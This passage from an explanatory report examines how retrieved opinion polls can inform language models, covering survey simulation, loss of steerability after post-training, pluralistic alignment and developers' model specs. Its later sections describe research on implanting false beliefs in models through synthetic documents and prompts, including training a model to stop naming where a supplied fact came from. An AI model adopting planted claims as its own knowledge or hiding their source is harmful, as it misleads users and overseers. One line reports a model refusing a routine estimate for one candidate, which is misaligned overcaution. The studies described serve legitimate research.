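Translation alone worked about as well as the English persona. Across ten countries and eight languages, it improved the score in more than 82 percent of 240 comparisons. A developer could therefore take figures from a fixed survey database and present them in the country's language. Carragher found that news searches in Russian and Chinese returned more state-controlled media, and using a fixed database would avoid this problem.

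The form of the data may be another reason for the weak German result. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) compares giving a model a survey respondent's answers as examples with turning those answers into a written description of the person's values. The written descriptions led to substantially smaller errors in predicting average answers for the United Kingdom and nine other countries and territories. They also did better than demographic descriptions, with the largest improvements in places that training text covers poorly, such as Ghana. ValuesRAG also supplies written summaries, but no one has compared the two forms for whole opinion distributions.

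When Liu and colleagues averaged the answers of people in all the surveyed countries, this world average matched most countries better than DeepSeek-R1's unaided answers did. Even the better scores should be compared with the world average, which a model with survey data in its prompt should at least beat.

### Why the newest survey wave fits best

Liu and colleagues also asked which period the models' unaided answers resembled. They used 75 questions that appeared in wave 5 (2005 to 2009), wave 6 (2010 to 2014) and wave 7 (2017 to 2022). For countries that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 matched fairly well, both models' answers were closest to wave 7.

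This result rules out a pull toward 2005 or 2012 strong enough to outweigh newer text, at least in those countries. It cannot show drift since wave 7, because the comparison contains no later survey. Suppose acceptance of evening messages was 60 percent in wave 6 and 50 percent in wave 7, and is 35 percent now. Of the surveys compared, wave 7 would be the closest match both for a model that estimates 49 percent, which is badly out of date, and for one that estimates 36 percent, which is nearly current.

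The same limit applies to the experiment with five distributions. The examples and the correct answers came from the same survey wave, which was also the wave the models resembled most before they received any data. The higher scores therefore show that survey data can bring a model's answers closer to those of a particular country, but not that newer data can replace an outdated estimate.

### How post-training can make a model harder to steer

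Steerability is how faithfully a model adopts a viewpoint specified in its context. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tests whether training a model to favor one view makes it less able to express the opposite one.

The researchers used everyday dilemmas on six cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism. Each question offers two reasonable actions, one for each pole of the dimension. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning to train copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 toward one pole at a time, with 12 runs per model. They saved each copy at several points during training and tested it on questions it had not trained on, including all questions about work and family. They also tried two forms of preference training, one on GPT-4.1 mini and one on Llama-3.1.

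At each point, they measured three things:

- **Default:** which action the model chose when the prompt favored neither pole.
- **Steerability:** whether it chose the matching action when told to follow a pole. A question counted only if the model succeeded for both poles.
- **Recognition:** whether it could identify which action expressed a given pole, without having to endorse it.

The models' default choices changed quickly, and with supervised fine-tuning they chose the trained pole on nearly all test questions early in the first pass through the data. Steerability started high and fell as training continued. In preference training, it fell further when the researchers loosened the penalty that keeps a model close to its original version. The models eventually chose the trained action whichever pole the prompt requested. Their ability to argue for the opposite view in their own words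 lasted longer, but it declined too.

A simple formula shows why preference training can turn a small preference into a strong one. Suppose every answer on one side earns at least Δ more reward than every answer on the other. For the theoretically best model under this kind of training,

new odds ≥ old odds × exp(βΔ)

where β is larger when the penalty for departing from the original model is weaker. If the two sides start out equally likely and Δ is 0.2, the favored side's probability rises to at least 88 percent when β is 10 and 99.8 percent when β is 30.

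This explains the change in default but not the loss of steerability. A model might recognize the requested view but not follow the instruction, or it might no longer recognize the view. Dierking and colleagues found mostly the second problem. Recognition and steerability often fell at similar rates, and models rarely followed the instruction on questions where they failed to recognize the view.

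The researchers then tried to repair the fully trained Llama-3.1 copies, whose recognition and steerability were both near zero, by training them briefly on recognition questions alone. Both measures rose above 90 percent on new questions, and the models mostly kept their trained default. This shows that the loss was reversible and that a developer can restore steerability while mostly keeping the default. It doesn't prove that lost recognition causes lost steerability, because the prompts for the two tasks have similar wording and training on one may help directly with the other.

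A retrieved poll can help a model answer as a group would only if the model can match the group's views to the available options. Evi-DA, for example, depends on the model judging what kind of person would choose each answer. If post-training has weakened that judgment, more recent polls won't restore it.

The experiment probably overstates the risk for ordinary chatbots, which are trained toward many goals at once instead of toward one extreme. It also gave the model descriptions of principles, not polls, and a model may still be able to copy a percentage from a poll after training has made a viewpoint hard for it to express. A developer could check for the problem by repeating the steering and recognition tests after each round of post-training.

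Dierking and colleagues also propose preventing the collapse during training. The developer specifies how often each perspective should appear and penalizes the model for departing from that mix. In preliminary tests, the penalty moved the model's answers closer to the target mix on one dimension while training still pushed the model toward one pole of another dimension.

### How well models track measured opinion

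In the 2024 election study by Parikh and colleagues, every model overestimated Kamala Harris's favorability, but the errors for Donald Trump went in both directions. The models usually placed his favorability 5 to 8 points lower than two of the five polls did, and they placed it higher than the other three did. Their average estimates for Trump were within about 10 points of each other, closer than their estimates for Harris.

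Parikh and colleagues suggest that the difference reflects a decade of coverage of Trump and much less material about Harris as a presidential candidate. If so, recent data would be most useful for new people and issues, but the models with internet access still overestimated Harris.

Some configurations changed their estimates for Trump almost daily, while GPT-4o gave the same figure throughout. Neither pattern shows whether a model was tracking opinion, because a constant estimate can be correct if opinion is stable, and an estimate can change every day without following the polls. Averaging the estimates over seven days did not remove the errors for Harris. Claude 3 Haiku declined to estimate Harris's favorability but not Trump's, so refusals may have skewed the comparison toward the models most willing to guess.

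In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) tested how the form of the prompt affects accuracy. They took 84 policy questions from a 2022 survey of about 60,000 Americans and divided the respondents into 20 groups by ideology, race and gender. They had GPT-4o mini estimate each group's answers to each question both by answering 20 times as an individual member of the group and by estimating the whole distribution at once.

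Asking for the distribution gave a closer match in 77 percent of the 1,680 combinations. The average error was 0.09 on a normalized Wasserstein scale, or an alignment score of about 0.91. The estimates were less accurate for conservative groups.

This study measures how well a model estimates opinion. It doesn't test whether the model keeps up with changes in opinion, because the prompts contained no survey results and the model's training data ran to October 2023, seven months after the survey's first release. The result is still useful for retrieval because it suggests that a developer who wants a report of public opinion should ask the model for percentages instead of having it simulate a crowd.

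### Why simulated answers vary less than people's

The simulated individuals in that study agreed with each other far too often. For many questions, the model gave the same answer all 20 times. The standard deviation of the simulated answers was 0.423 lower than for real people's answers. The directly estimated distributions were slightly too spread out, with a standard deviation 0.042 too high.

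Gong, Sanders and Schneier attribute this to the model's strong tendency to give the most probable answer. Suppose 44 percent of managers and 34 percent of other adults accept evening messages. If one adult in ten is a manager, 35 percent accept them overall. A model that always gives the most probable answer will say no whether it answers as a manager or as anyone else, because most people in both groups say no. A simulated poll would then show that nobody accepts evening messages, and adding more simulated people would not help.

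The law of total variance gives a more general explanation:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)]

Y is a person's answer, and X is the description in the prompt, such as the person's age and job. The first term on the right is the variation between people with different descriptions. The second is the average variation among people who share a description. Real people of the same age and job still disagree, but if a model gives everyone with the same description the same answer, the second term is zero.

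More detailed descriptions reduce the problem because they distinguish people who would otherwise look identical. But in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, simulated answers still varied much less than people's, even when the prompts described each person's values.

### Restoring the spread without moving the average

A common remedy is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes less likely answers more probable. If pₖ is the model's probability for option k, the new probability is proportional to

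pₖ^(1/T)

where a temperature T above 1 flattens the distribution. On an ordered scale, this also tends to pull the average toward the middle, so it can make the answers more varied but the estimate of average opinion less accurate.

*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* proposes a correction that keeps the average fixed. The adjusted probability qₖ is proportional to

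pₖ^(1/T) × exp(βrₖ)

where rₖ is the numerical value of option k. Software chooses β, which here has nothing to do with training, so that the average is the same as before the adjustment. The table shows an invented example with four options and T = 3.

| Distribution | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 80% | 8% | 2% | 2.02 | 0.51 |
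| Higher temperature only | 22% | 44% | 21% | 13% | 2.24 | 0.94 |
| Average kept fixed | 30% | 46% | 16% | 8% | 2.02 | 0.88 |

Choosing T requires real survey answers. The researchers fitted it on all but one of their questions, applied it to the remaining question, and repeated this for each question. The adjusted distributions matched the variation in people's answers much more closely.

The method has no effect on yes-or-no questions. With only two options, the average determines both percentages, so keeping it fixed leaves the distribution unchanged. The method also preserves any error in the average. If a model's estimate reflects opinion in 2018, the adjusted answers will be more varied but still centered on the 2018 average.

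## Reporting public opinion and adopting it

Even if a model follows an accurate poll exactly, whether the poll justifies its answer depends on whether the model is reporting what people think, answering as a group would, or giving its own advice.

### What a poll can justify

A report of public opinion needs an accurate figure and a date. If a model reports that 35 percent of adults found evening work messages acceptable in March 2026, that statement will still be true in 2030, even if opinion has changed. Without the date, it becomes false when opinion changes. The model can give this answer without having its own view of evening messages.

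To answer as a group would, a model needs that group's opinion distribution. If 44 percent of managers accept evening messages, the national figure of 35 percent is nine points too low for them. An accurate distribution lets the model report how managers would answer, but it doesn't show that their answers are right.

A model that adopts the majority view uses it to decide what to advise. A poll shows that most adults don't find evening messages acceptable, but to conclude that the model should advise against sending them, a developer also has to assume that the majority view should guide the model. A larger or more recent poll makes the finding more certain but doesn't support that assumption.

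### Should the majority view guide a model?

One argument for the assumption is that people should have some influence over advice that affects them, and following public opinion gives them that influence. For example, if chatbots treat evening messages as normal, employees will receive more of them, including employees who have never used a chatbot.

A national poll is a crude way to do this because it counts everyone equally, however much the issue affects them. Suppose employees make up 60 percent of adults, and 25 percent of them accept evening messages, as do 50 percent of other adults. The national figure is 35 percent, which understates opposition among the employees who receive the messages. The mismatch is worse for a question about a small religious group's dress, where nearly all the respondents are outsiders. Supporters can reply that a developer should use subgroup data where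 it exists, and that a rough measure of what people want is better than none.

Another argument for adopting public opinion is that it provides a check on developers. A model without polls still has stances, and Santurkar and colleagues found that human feedback had tilted them toward groups that nobody had elected to represent the public. Outsiders can compare a model's advice with a published poll more easily than they can inspect a developer's preferences. However, a developer that reports the whole distribution of opinion and endorses no side also keeps its own views out of the answer, so this argument doesn't favor adoption over reporting.

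The main objection is that majorities can be wrong. In a society where most people accepted slavery, a model that followed the prevailing view would have defended it. The best reply is that developers can be wrong too, and there is no agreed list of correct moral answers to use instead. A model that follows opinion will at least improve when opinion does, but only after most people have changed their minds. Until then, its answers will oppose the reformers, and if its advice influences users, it may also enlarge the majority it follows, as in the earlier feedback example.

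Minorities are especially at risk, because a majority may support taking away their rights. Supporters can answer that a developer should set fixed limits that no poll can change, as a constitution limits a legislature. This is a good answer, but it weakens the original claim, because the majority then guides the model only within limits that someone else has to write. If the developer writes them, its own views again decide the questions where those views matter most.

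### Deliberative polling

Another objection is that a quick answer to a pollster isn't a considered judgment. Respondents may never have thought about the question, and they rarely hear the other side's arguments before answering. The political scientist James Fishkin proposed deliberative polling in 1988 to address this. Organizers survey a random sample and give the participants balanced briefing materials. The participants then discuss the issue in small moderated groups, question experts and answer the same survey again.

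The second survey estimates what the public would think if it had time to learn about the issue and discuss it. That is better evidence than an ordinary poll for a developer who wants public judgment to guide a model. It can be worse for reporting what people think now, because most of the public hasn't taken part in any discussion. If acceptance of evening messages rose from 35 to 48 percent during the event, 35 percent would still be the better estimate of current opinion.

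Deliberative polls are also slow and expensive, so they cover few issues and soon go out of date. With 500 participants, a result near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 4.4 points. Whoever writes the briefing materials can bias the result by choosing which evidence to include, and a well-informed majority can still vote to harm a minority.

### Three kinds of pluralism

A developer has options besides the majority's view and its own. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways for a model to represent people who disagree.

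An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, a term in political science for the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable. For a question x, the window is

W(x) = {y : y is a reasonable answer to x}

An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Developers can add restrictions, such as safety requirements. Sorensen and colleagues suggest finding the range of reasonable answers by surveying people, grouping similar answers and dropping those with too little support.

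Retrieved polls could keep such a window current. Suppose 35 percent of adults find evening messages acceptable, 38 percent accept them only in emergencies, 24 percent never accept them, and 3 percent would fine employers who send them. With a threshold of 5 percent, the model would present the first three positions but leave out the fine, even if a young movement is demanding it and will have many more supporters in ten years. The threshold therefore recreates the problem that Bender and Gebru raised about marginal perspectives, unless the developer also includes answers based on the evidence for them.

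Polls also help models avoid false balance. A model that lists several views without saying how many people hold each can make a fringe position look as common as a popular one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, and note that models in 2024 struggled to do so. A model with a recent poll in its context could copy the figures.

Developers can also train this behavior. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to teach a single small model to present several perspectives. Retrieval could complement such training by updating the list of views, which may go out of date even though the habit of presenting several doesn't.

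Steerable pluralism applies the steerability that Dierking and colleagues tested to perspectives such as a culture, a philosophy or a political outlook. Retrieved data can show what members of a group think, but it can also lead a developer to treat the group as having one opinion. If 44 percent of managers accept evening messages, managers have no single view for the model to express. Polls also can't determine which perspectives to allow, so the developer has to decide.

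A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. Opinion distributions are most useful for this kind of model because it has to match them. The method suits simulated surveys much better than advice. If 100 managers asked such a model whether to send a message tonight, about 35 would be told yes and 65 no, at random. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that such a model would often express harmful opinions that are common, and they ask which population a general chatbot should match.

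*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the choice of population from the choice of what kind of pluralism to use. The population may be everyone surveyed, a country or region, or a subgroup. A developer who says a model reflects current opinion therefore needs to specify both the population and how the model represents it.

None of the three definitions requires a model to endorse the majority view. Overton pluralism conflicts with endorsing it whenever several answers are reasonable, because the model would leave out the other reasonable answers.

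### Putting an ethical policy in the context

Rao, Khandelwal and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical Reasoning over Moral Alignment*, propose keeping most moral positions out of the weights. The developer would train a model to reason well about ethics in general, and the people who build or use an application would put an ethical policy in the prompt. Such a policy ranks some moral principles above others. The prompt p combines the task τ, the policy π and the user's input x:

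p = P(τ, π, x)

An answer is ethically consistent if it is a valid response to x under the policy π. If π is too vague to settle the matter, the model should answer that it can't decide.

Policies can be more or less specific. In one of the test dilemmas, Monica has done most of the work on a research paper, and her sick friend Aisha asks to be first author to improve her chances of getting into a PhD program. "Loyalty over objective impartiality" is an abstract policy. A more specific one ranks loyalty to a friend above professional impartiality, and the most specific names Aisha and the norms of scientific publishing. Rao and colleagues favor the middle level, which is clear enough to apply but can still be reused in other cases.

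The researchers tested five OpenAI models on four dilemmas with 18 policies each. GPT-4 gave the expected answer 93 percent of the time, GPT-3.5-turbo 68 percent, and GPT-3 53 percent, about the rate expected from guessing. The researchers wrote the expected answers themselves, and each of five human annotators agreed with only 45 to 51 of the 72. Every policy had a definite expected answer, so the experiment didn't test whether a model can detect when a policy leaves a question open.

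The models' weights still affected their answers. In a dilemma between an individual's preferences and a village's customs, all the models tended to keep their original answer even when the policy favored the customs. GPT-3.5-turbo, which had more training on human feedback than the related model text-davinci-003, scored below that model's 83 percent. Rao and colleagues suggest that aggressive alignment makes a model rigid, which fits Dierking and colleagues' later results.

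A poll could help someone write an ethical policy, but it isn't one. People may object to evening work messages because they value rest, or because they think unpaid work is unfair. These reasons lead to different advice about employees who are paid extra to be on call, since only the objection about rest still applies to them. A poll that records only approval or disapproval doesn't show which principle to rank first.

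Correct answers also don't prove that a model is following a policy. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compares how models reach decisions under organizations' policies. In one domain, models were about equally accurate even though some matched the policy's decision process much better than others. Belief depth, which is how far a model treats supplied material as its own knowledge, needs separate tests.

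Rao and colleagues would still allow training a model on a small set of broad values that the community shares, because they accept that a completely unfiltered model could cause harm.

### From a survey answer to conduct

Even if a developer decides that public values should guide a model, someone has to work out what those values imply for a particular request. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied this step in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, using a dataset called Re³Culture. They recruited more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Each participant filled in standard questionnaires about general values, such as conformity and self-direction. The participants then chose realistic situations they considered culturally important, ranked the values that should guide a response, and wrote a response themselves.

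The questionnaires barely predicted the rankings. When two values had different priorities in a situation, a participant's questionnaire put them in the right order about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Questionnaires from other participants with very different values did worse, so the answers contained some information.

This result probably understates what polls can do. A language model translated the values people chose into the questionnaire's ten categories, and any mistakes it made would have lowered the score. Predicting one person's priorities is also harder than predicting a group's average. Most importantly, the questionnaire measured general values. A poll about evening messages asks about a particular kind of conduct, so it should be a better guide to that conduct.

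Value priorities depend on the subject. Averaged over the four countries, conformity had more weight than self-direction in questions of law, rights and social justice (0.201 compared with 0.153), but self-direction had much more weight than conformity in personal life choices (0.361 compared with 0.115). A developer who retrieved a country's overall value profile and applied it to every request would miss this reversal.

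People can also agree on an answer for different reasons. One participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation, but the Singapore participant stressed accuracy, while the China participant stressed public safety and social order. A model given only their shared answer couldn't predict what either would think of a true report that might cause panic.

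Asking people to rank their values preserves some of this detail. A language model classified 95.3 percent of the written responses as consistent with the participant's ranking. When the researchers swapped the top two values, the figure fell to 84.5 percent. The order matters, but most responses fit either order, so even a ranking often doesn't determine which answer to give.

User ratings are a poor substitute for either kind of data. In a set of chatbot conversations about values and controversial topics, users explaining why they preferred a response cited its helpfulness in 55.7 percent of explanations and agreement with its values in only 11.4 percent.

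Yao and colleagues also asked participants separately what they personally wanted and what they thought their community expected. The answers were similar but not the same, and the researchers note that perceived expectations may lag behind what people want. This makes "the prevailing view" ambiguous. If most employees dislike evening messages but believe that everyone else accepts them, a model that followed the perceived norm would help sustain a practice that few people want.

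The poll on evening messages shows how much a result can leave undecided. Suppose a hospital nurse calls in sick for a shift that starts at six, and at ten the night before, the ward manager asks a chatbot to write to the nursing team to find a replacement. The model has the recent poll in its context.

If the model applied the majority view, it would suggest waiting until morning, which would be too late. The poll didn't cover emergencies, and many of the people who object to evening messages would probably make an exception for patients. Even a poll about emergencies wouldn't settle the question. The hospital may have an on-call list, in which case the manager should contact the people on it first. Some nurses may have asked for extra shifts, and others may have just finished a shift.

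A sensible response would be to write the message now, ask whether there is an on-call list, and make clear that nobody needs to reply unless they want the shift. The poll affects this answer modestly, as a reason to limit the number of recipients and the pressure on them. If the manager instead wanted to announce next month's schedule, the poll would be a good reason to suggest sending the message in the morning, but it would hardly justify refusing to write it if the manager still preferred to send it at night.

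### Learning how values change

In response to the objection that majorities can be wrong, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *ProgressGym* that a model that merely follows current values tends to reinforce the status quo. They want models to learn how moral progress happens by training on history, an aim they call progress alignment.

ProgressGym is a set of tools for testing the idea. The researchers collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and used it to train Llama 3 models of two sizes for each of nine centuries. Each model stands in for the people of its time. The researchers converted each model's answers to a set of moral questions into 19 numbers that describe its values.

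The framework has three challenges. In PG-Follow, an algorithm receives evidence of each century's values in turn and has to keep a model close to them. The score is

U = Σ sim(φ(hₙ), φ(mₙ))

Here hₙ is the historical model for century n, mₙ is the model the algorithm has produced by then, φ maps each model to its 19 numbers, and sim is cosine similarity. PG-Predict also rewards closeness to the values of later centuries. PG-Coevolve also lets the AI influence the simulated society by training the historical model on the AI's outputs, then checks whether that society moved toward the values that real societies later held.

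Retrieving current polls serves the same purpose as PG-Follow, on a scale of years instead of centuries. A dated series of polls could also help predict opinion, but extrapolating trends is unreliable. If acceptance of evening messages fell from 60 percent in 2016 to 35 percent in 2026, a straight line would reach zero in 2040, which is hard to believe.

Prediction also requires a moral premise. PG-Predict and PG-Coevolve count movement toward later values as progress, so if tolerance declined, they would reward a model for predicting the decline. Qiu and colleagues have good examples of progress, including the abolition of slavery, but people recognize abolition as progress because of the reasons for it, not because it came later. The historical record is also narrow, since more than 99 percent of the documents are in English.

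### Developers' rules on contested questions

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. The current version dates from October 29, 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand human values so they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

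*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a passage of the Spec which states that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides what a person really wants or "what future society should choose". The model may raise considerations that could change a user's mind, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as one the user has already made. A model that acted on its own forecast of moral progress would conflict with this passage.

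The Spec also ranks sources of instruction. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* give the order as root, system, developer, user and guideline, and state that no conversation can override the root-level rules. Mowshowitz reports that the October revision left this hierarchy and the Spec's red lines essentially unchanged, and that the Spec is still the only source of root-level rules. A poll in the model's context therefore can't override these rules, no matter how large a majority it shows.

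Polls can matter more below that level. Since October 2025, the Spec has allowed a model to give tool outputs, such as search results, some implicit authority when this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the latest version adds a default on following relevant social norms. This default is the closest the Spec comes to adopting public opinion, and a recent poll could help a model identify current norms. But a social norm is different from a majority opinion on a political issue. In August 2025, OpenAI cited the Spec's statement that a model should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, so someone who wants help arguing for an unpopular policy should get it whatever the polls show.

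Anthropic's equivalent document is its constitution for Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's principles and rules of action. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic directs Claude to treat contested political questions evenhandedly and, by default, to keep its opinions on them to itself. The constitution also contains a short list of hard constraints that no instruction can remove. Under both documents, a model can report a poll on abortion or immigration without taking the majority's side.

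Public opinion can also influence the rules themselves. In work it described in August 2025, OpenAI asked people to rank four possible responses to each of a set of prompts, then had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Spec. Comparing the rankings could show where the public disagrees with the Spec. OpenAI acknowledged that the reasoning model's earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than the Spec's wording. The following month, OpenAI revised several passages of the Spec in response to public input. This process is much slower than retrieving a poll, and OpenAI's staff decide which results to act on, but it lets people examine a majority's view before a model applies it.

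## Reciting an opinion and holding it

Suppose a model has the evening-messages poll in its context, and the developer wants it to apply the majority's view. A tester asks whether managers should message staff at night about routine work, and the model says they should not. The model may have taken on a value that will also affect its other work, or it may only be restating the poll. The tester can't tell which from a single answer, so they have to check what the model does when the subject comes up indirectly or when a user disagrees.

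### How to test belief depth

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) measures belief depth, which is how far a model treats supplied material as its own knowledge. The tests cover generality, robustness and internal representation.

Generality is whether the model uses the claim in related tasks. A model that held the view about evening messages might write a staff scheduling program that saves routine notices until morning, even if the user had not mentioned the issue. Robustness is whether the model keeps the claim when it examines its own answer or someone argues against it. To test internal representation, researchers look at activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They check whether the supplied claim produces activations like those for statements the model treats as true.

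Even if a model passed all of these tests, that would not settle whether language models have beliefs. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) state in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* that by a model's "belief" they mean only that the model behaves as if it believed the claim.

Internal representation is the hardest of the three to test for values. Researchers usually find the activations associated with truth by using statements they know to be true or false, but people disagree about which moral statements are true. A tester would also need to ask each question many times, because *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that models' answers about values vary when the same question is repeated.

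### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

Slocum and colleagues tried to make Llama 3.3 70B accept 24 false facts, which they grouped by how plausible the model would find them.

| Class | Example | Conflict with training |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | None |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Contradicts reports of the event |
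| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Contradicts specialist knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic science |

The researchers compared three methods. For prompting, they had another model write 20 system prompts designed to be as convincing as possible, then used the most effective one. Mechanistic editing directly changes selected weights to replace one association with another. Synthetic document fine-tuning trains the model on machine-written news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the false fact as true. For each fact, they used 40,000 such documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

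One of the false facts was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether the model would apply this fact in other contexts, the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures in commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The baking temperature affects all of these tasks, though none is a direct question about it.

Prompting did about as well here as training on synthetic documents, while mechanistic editing mostly failed. With either prompting or training, the model consistently used all but the egregious false facts in practical tasks. The false facts also affected its estimates of quantities several steps removed from them.

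The difference appeared when the researchers challenged the models. They instructed each model to reason from first principles, asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns. The prompted model often gave up the false facts, while the model trained on synthetic documents usually kept all but the least plausible ones.

Even the model trained on the inverse cube law was inconsistent. It used the law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

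The evidence from activations is mixed. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that separates true statements from false ones by their activations. It classed most of the false facts as true and the real facts they replaced as false, whether the false facts came from a prompt or from training. A stricter probe, trained specifically to identify implanted falsehoods in a smaller model, detected all the false facts from prompts and missed only the most plausible of those learned from synthetic documents. The researchers acknowledge that activations can differ for reasons unrelated to disbelief, such as unusual wording in the synthetic documents.

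The result on generality is encouraging for retrieval because it suggests that a poll in the context can influence related tasks without any change to the weights. The result on robustness is harder to apply because every supplied fact was false. When the prompted model abandoned a supplied fact, it usually moved toward the truth, which is what a user would want. The experiment did not test whether the model would keep an accurate figure when faced with mistaken objections, which is what a developer who retrieves a genuine poll wants.

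### Training a model to accept what its prompt supplies

Synthetic document fine-tuning requires a new round of training for every set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger tried to avoid this with prompt-conditioned synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model once to treat any fact in a marked part of its prompt as if it had learned that fact in training. Each training document follows a system prompt that contains the fact the document assumes. After training, the researchers put a new fact in the same part of the prompt.

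They built the method to study how models behave under false beliefs, and they describe it as a research tool, not one for deployed models. But it would also suit a developer who wanted to update opinion data often, since only the text in the prompt would need to change.

The main measure, the belief rate, is the share of responses that use the supplied fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions about facts it had not trained on, the original Qwen3-8B model had a belief rate of 0.09. The rate rose to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Most of the gain came from the first 100 facts, and each tenfold increase after that added about 0.1. Every fact came with 100 documents, so the amount of training grew with the number of facts.

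The original model's score of 0.09 understates how often it followed the supplied facts, because the researchers count a response that names the source as a failure. In a smaller test, the model followed the supplied fact in 30 percent of responses, but only 8 percent of responses did so without naming the source. The researchers want the model to present the fact as its own knowledge, whereas a model that reports polls should name its source.

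On questions that required several steps of reasoning, the newly trained model used most kinds of supplied fact nearly as often as models trained on each fact individually. In practical tasks, such as debugging code, it was much more likely than those models to cite the prompt. When the researchers asked whether it was sure and then told it that authoritative sources stated the opposite, it kept the supplied facts more often than the original model did, but less often than the models trained on individual facts.

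Facts dated after the knowledge cutoff were an exception in every test. The model had no earlier knowledge of the events, so it attributed the facts to the prompt. New polls are also dated after the cutoff, so if a developer wants the model to treat them as its own knowledge, Sutradhar and Roger's method might work least well for the data the developer most wants to update.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward responses that followed the fact without citing the prompt. This raised the belief rate further but made the measure less trustworthy, because the model may have learned to stop mentioning its source. So they also examined its activations with a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates activations partway through the computation into words the model is inclined to produce. When the original model processed a false fact, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared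 often. In the trained models, they appeared no more often than for true facts. This is evidence against hidden disbelief, although a model could represent doubt in a way the lens does not detect.

Training a model to accept its prompt would also make planted documents more dangerous, because the model would be less likely to say where a false poll came from.

### Persona prompts under pressure

Both studies concern facts, and Slocum and colleagues leave normative beliefs, such as moral views, for future work. Developers can already write synthetic documents about values. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes training a model on documents that explain a constitution's rules, followed by two more training stages. But we have to infer from other experiments whether a value in the prompt behaves like a fact in the prompt.

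*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) is the closest comparison. The researchers gave three small open models 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and deliberately malicious ones. Each persona had a constitution of about ten first-person statements. The researchers compared a system prompt, training, and activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's activations while it answers.

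The training had two stages. In the first, a larger model answered questions with the constitution in its prompt, and the smaller model learned to prefer those answers to its own. In the second, the smaller model wrote about its own character and held conversations with itself, then trained on the results.

To see whether the persona went deeper than role-play, the researchers asked each model 500 questions and told it to drop any role and answer as its real self. A separate classifier then tried to identify the persona from the answer. Personas from system prompts often disappeared, and the models answered in the tone of a generic helpful assistant. Personas from steering held up well in two models but poorly in Qwen 2.5 7B. Personas from training were the most robust on average.

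In another test, the original model wrote the first answer in a conversation and the trained model continued from there. The classifier's F1 score, an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect, was between 0.86 and 0.95 for models with both training stages and between 0.66 and 0.84 for models with only the first. The second stage therefore helped the models keep their persona when the first answer did not show it.

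A value supplied only in the prompt would probably also give way more easily than a trained one, but the evidence is indirect. Most of the personas are styles of speech, and the classifier judged how an answer sounded. A model could stop sounding loving and still give considerate advice. The models were also instructed to drop their roles during the test, so a prompted model that dropped its role was following its latest instruction. A user who argues against a value without asking the model to abandon it applies a different kind of pressure.

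Models can also fail to defend values that come from training. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) tests ten models with prompts that invite them to criticize particular values. All ten criticized stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, conformity and tradition, and elaborated on the harms of these values instead of defending them. They defended other values more. A developer who trained a model to respect a community's traditions would therefore still need to test whether it remained respectful when asked a critical question.

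### When self-description and behavior differ

A model can also say it holds a value that barely affects what it does. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested this by prompting 12 models to adopt an agreeable persona. The models filled in a personality questionnaire, then took a test of sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's opinion. In the test, each model answered a moral dilemma, then received it again with an opposing opinion from the user, and the researchers recorded whether it switched sides.

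They used logistic regression to see how well each score revealed that the agreeable persona was in use. The coefficient, β, describes how the odds change when a score rises by one standard deviation:

new odds = old odds × exp(β)

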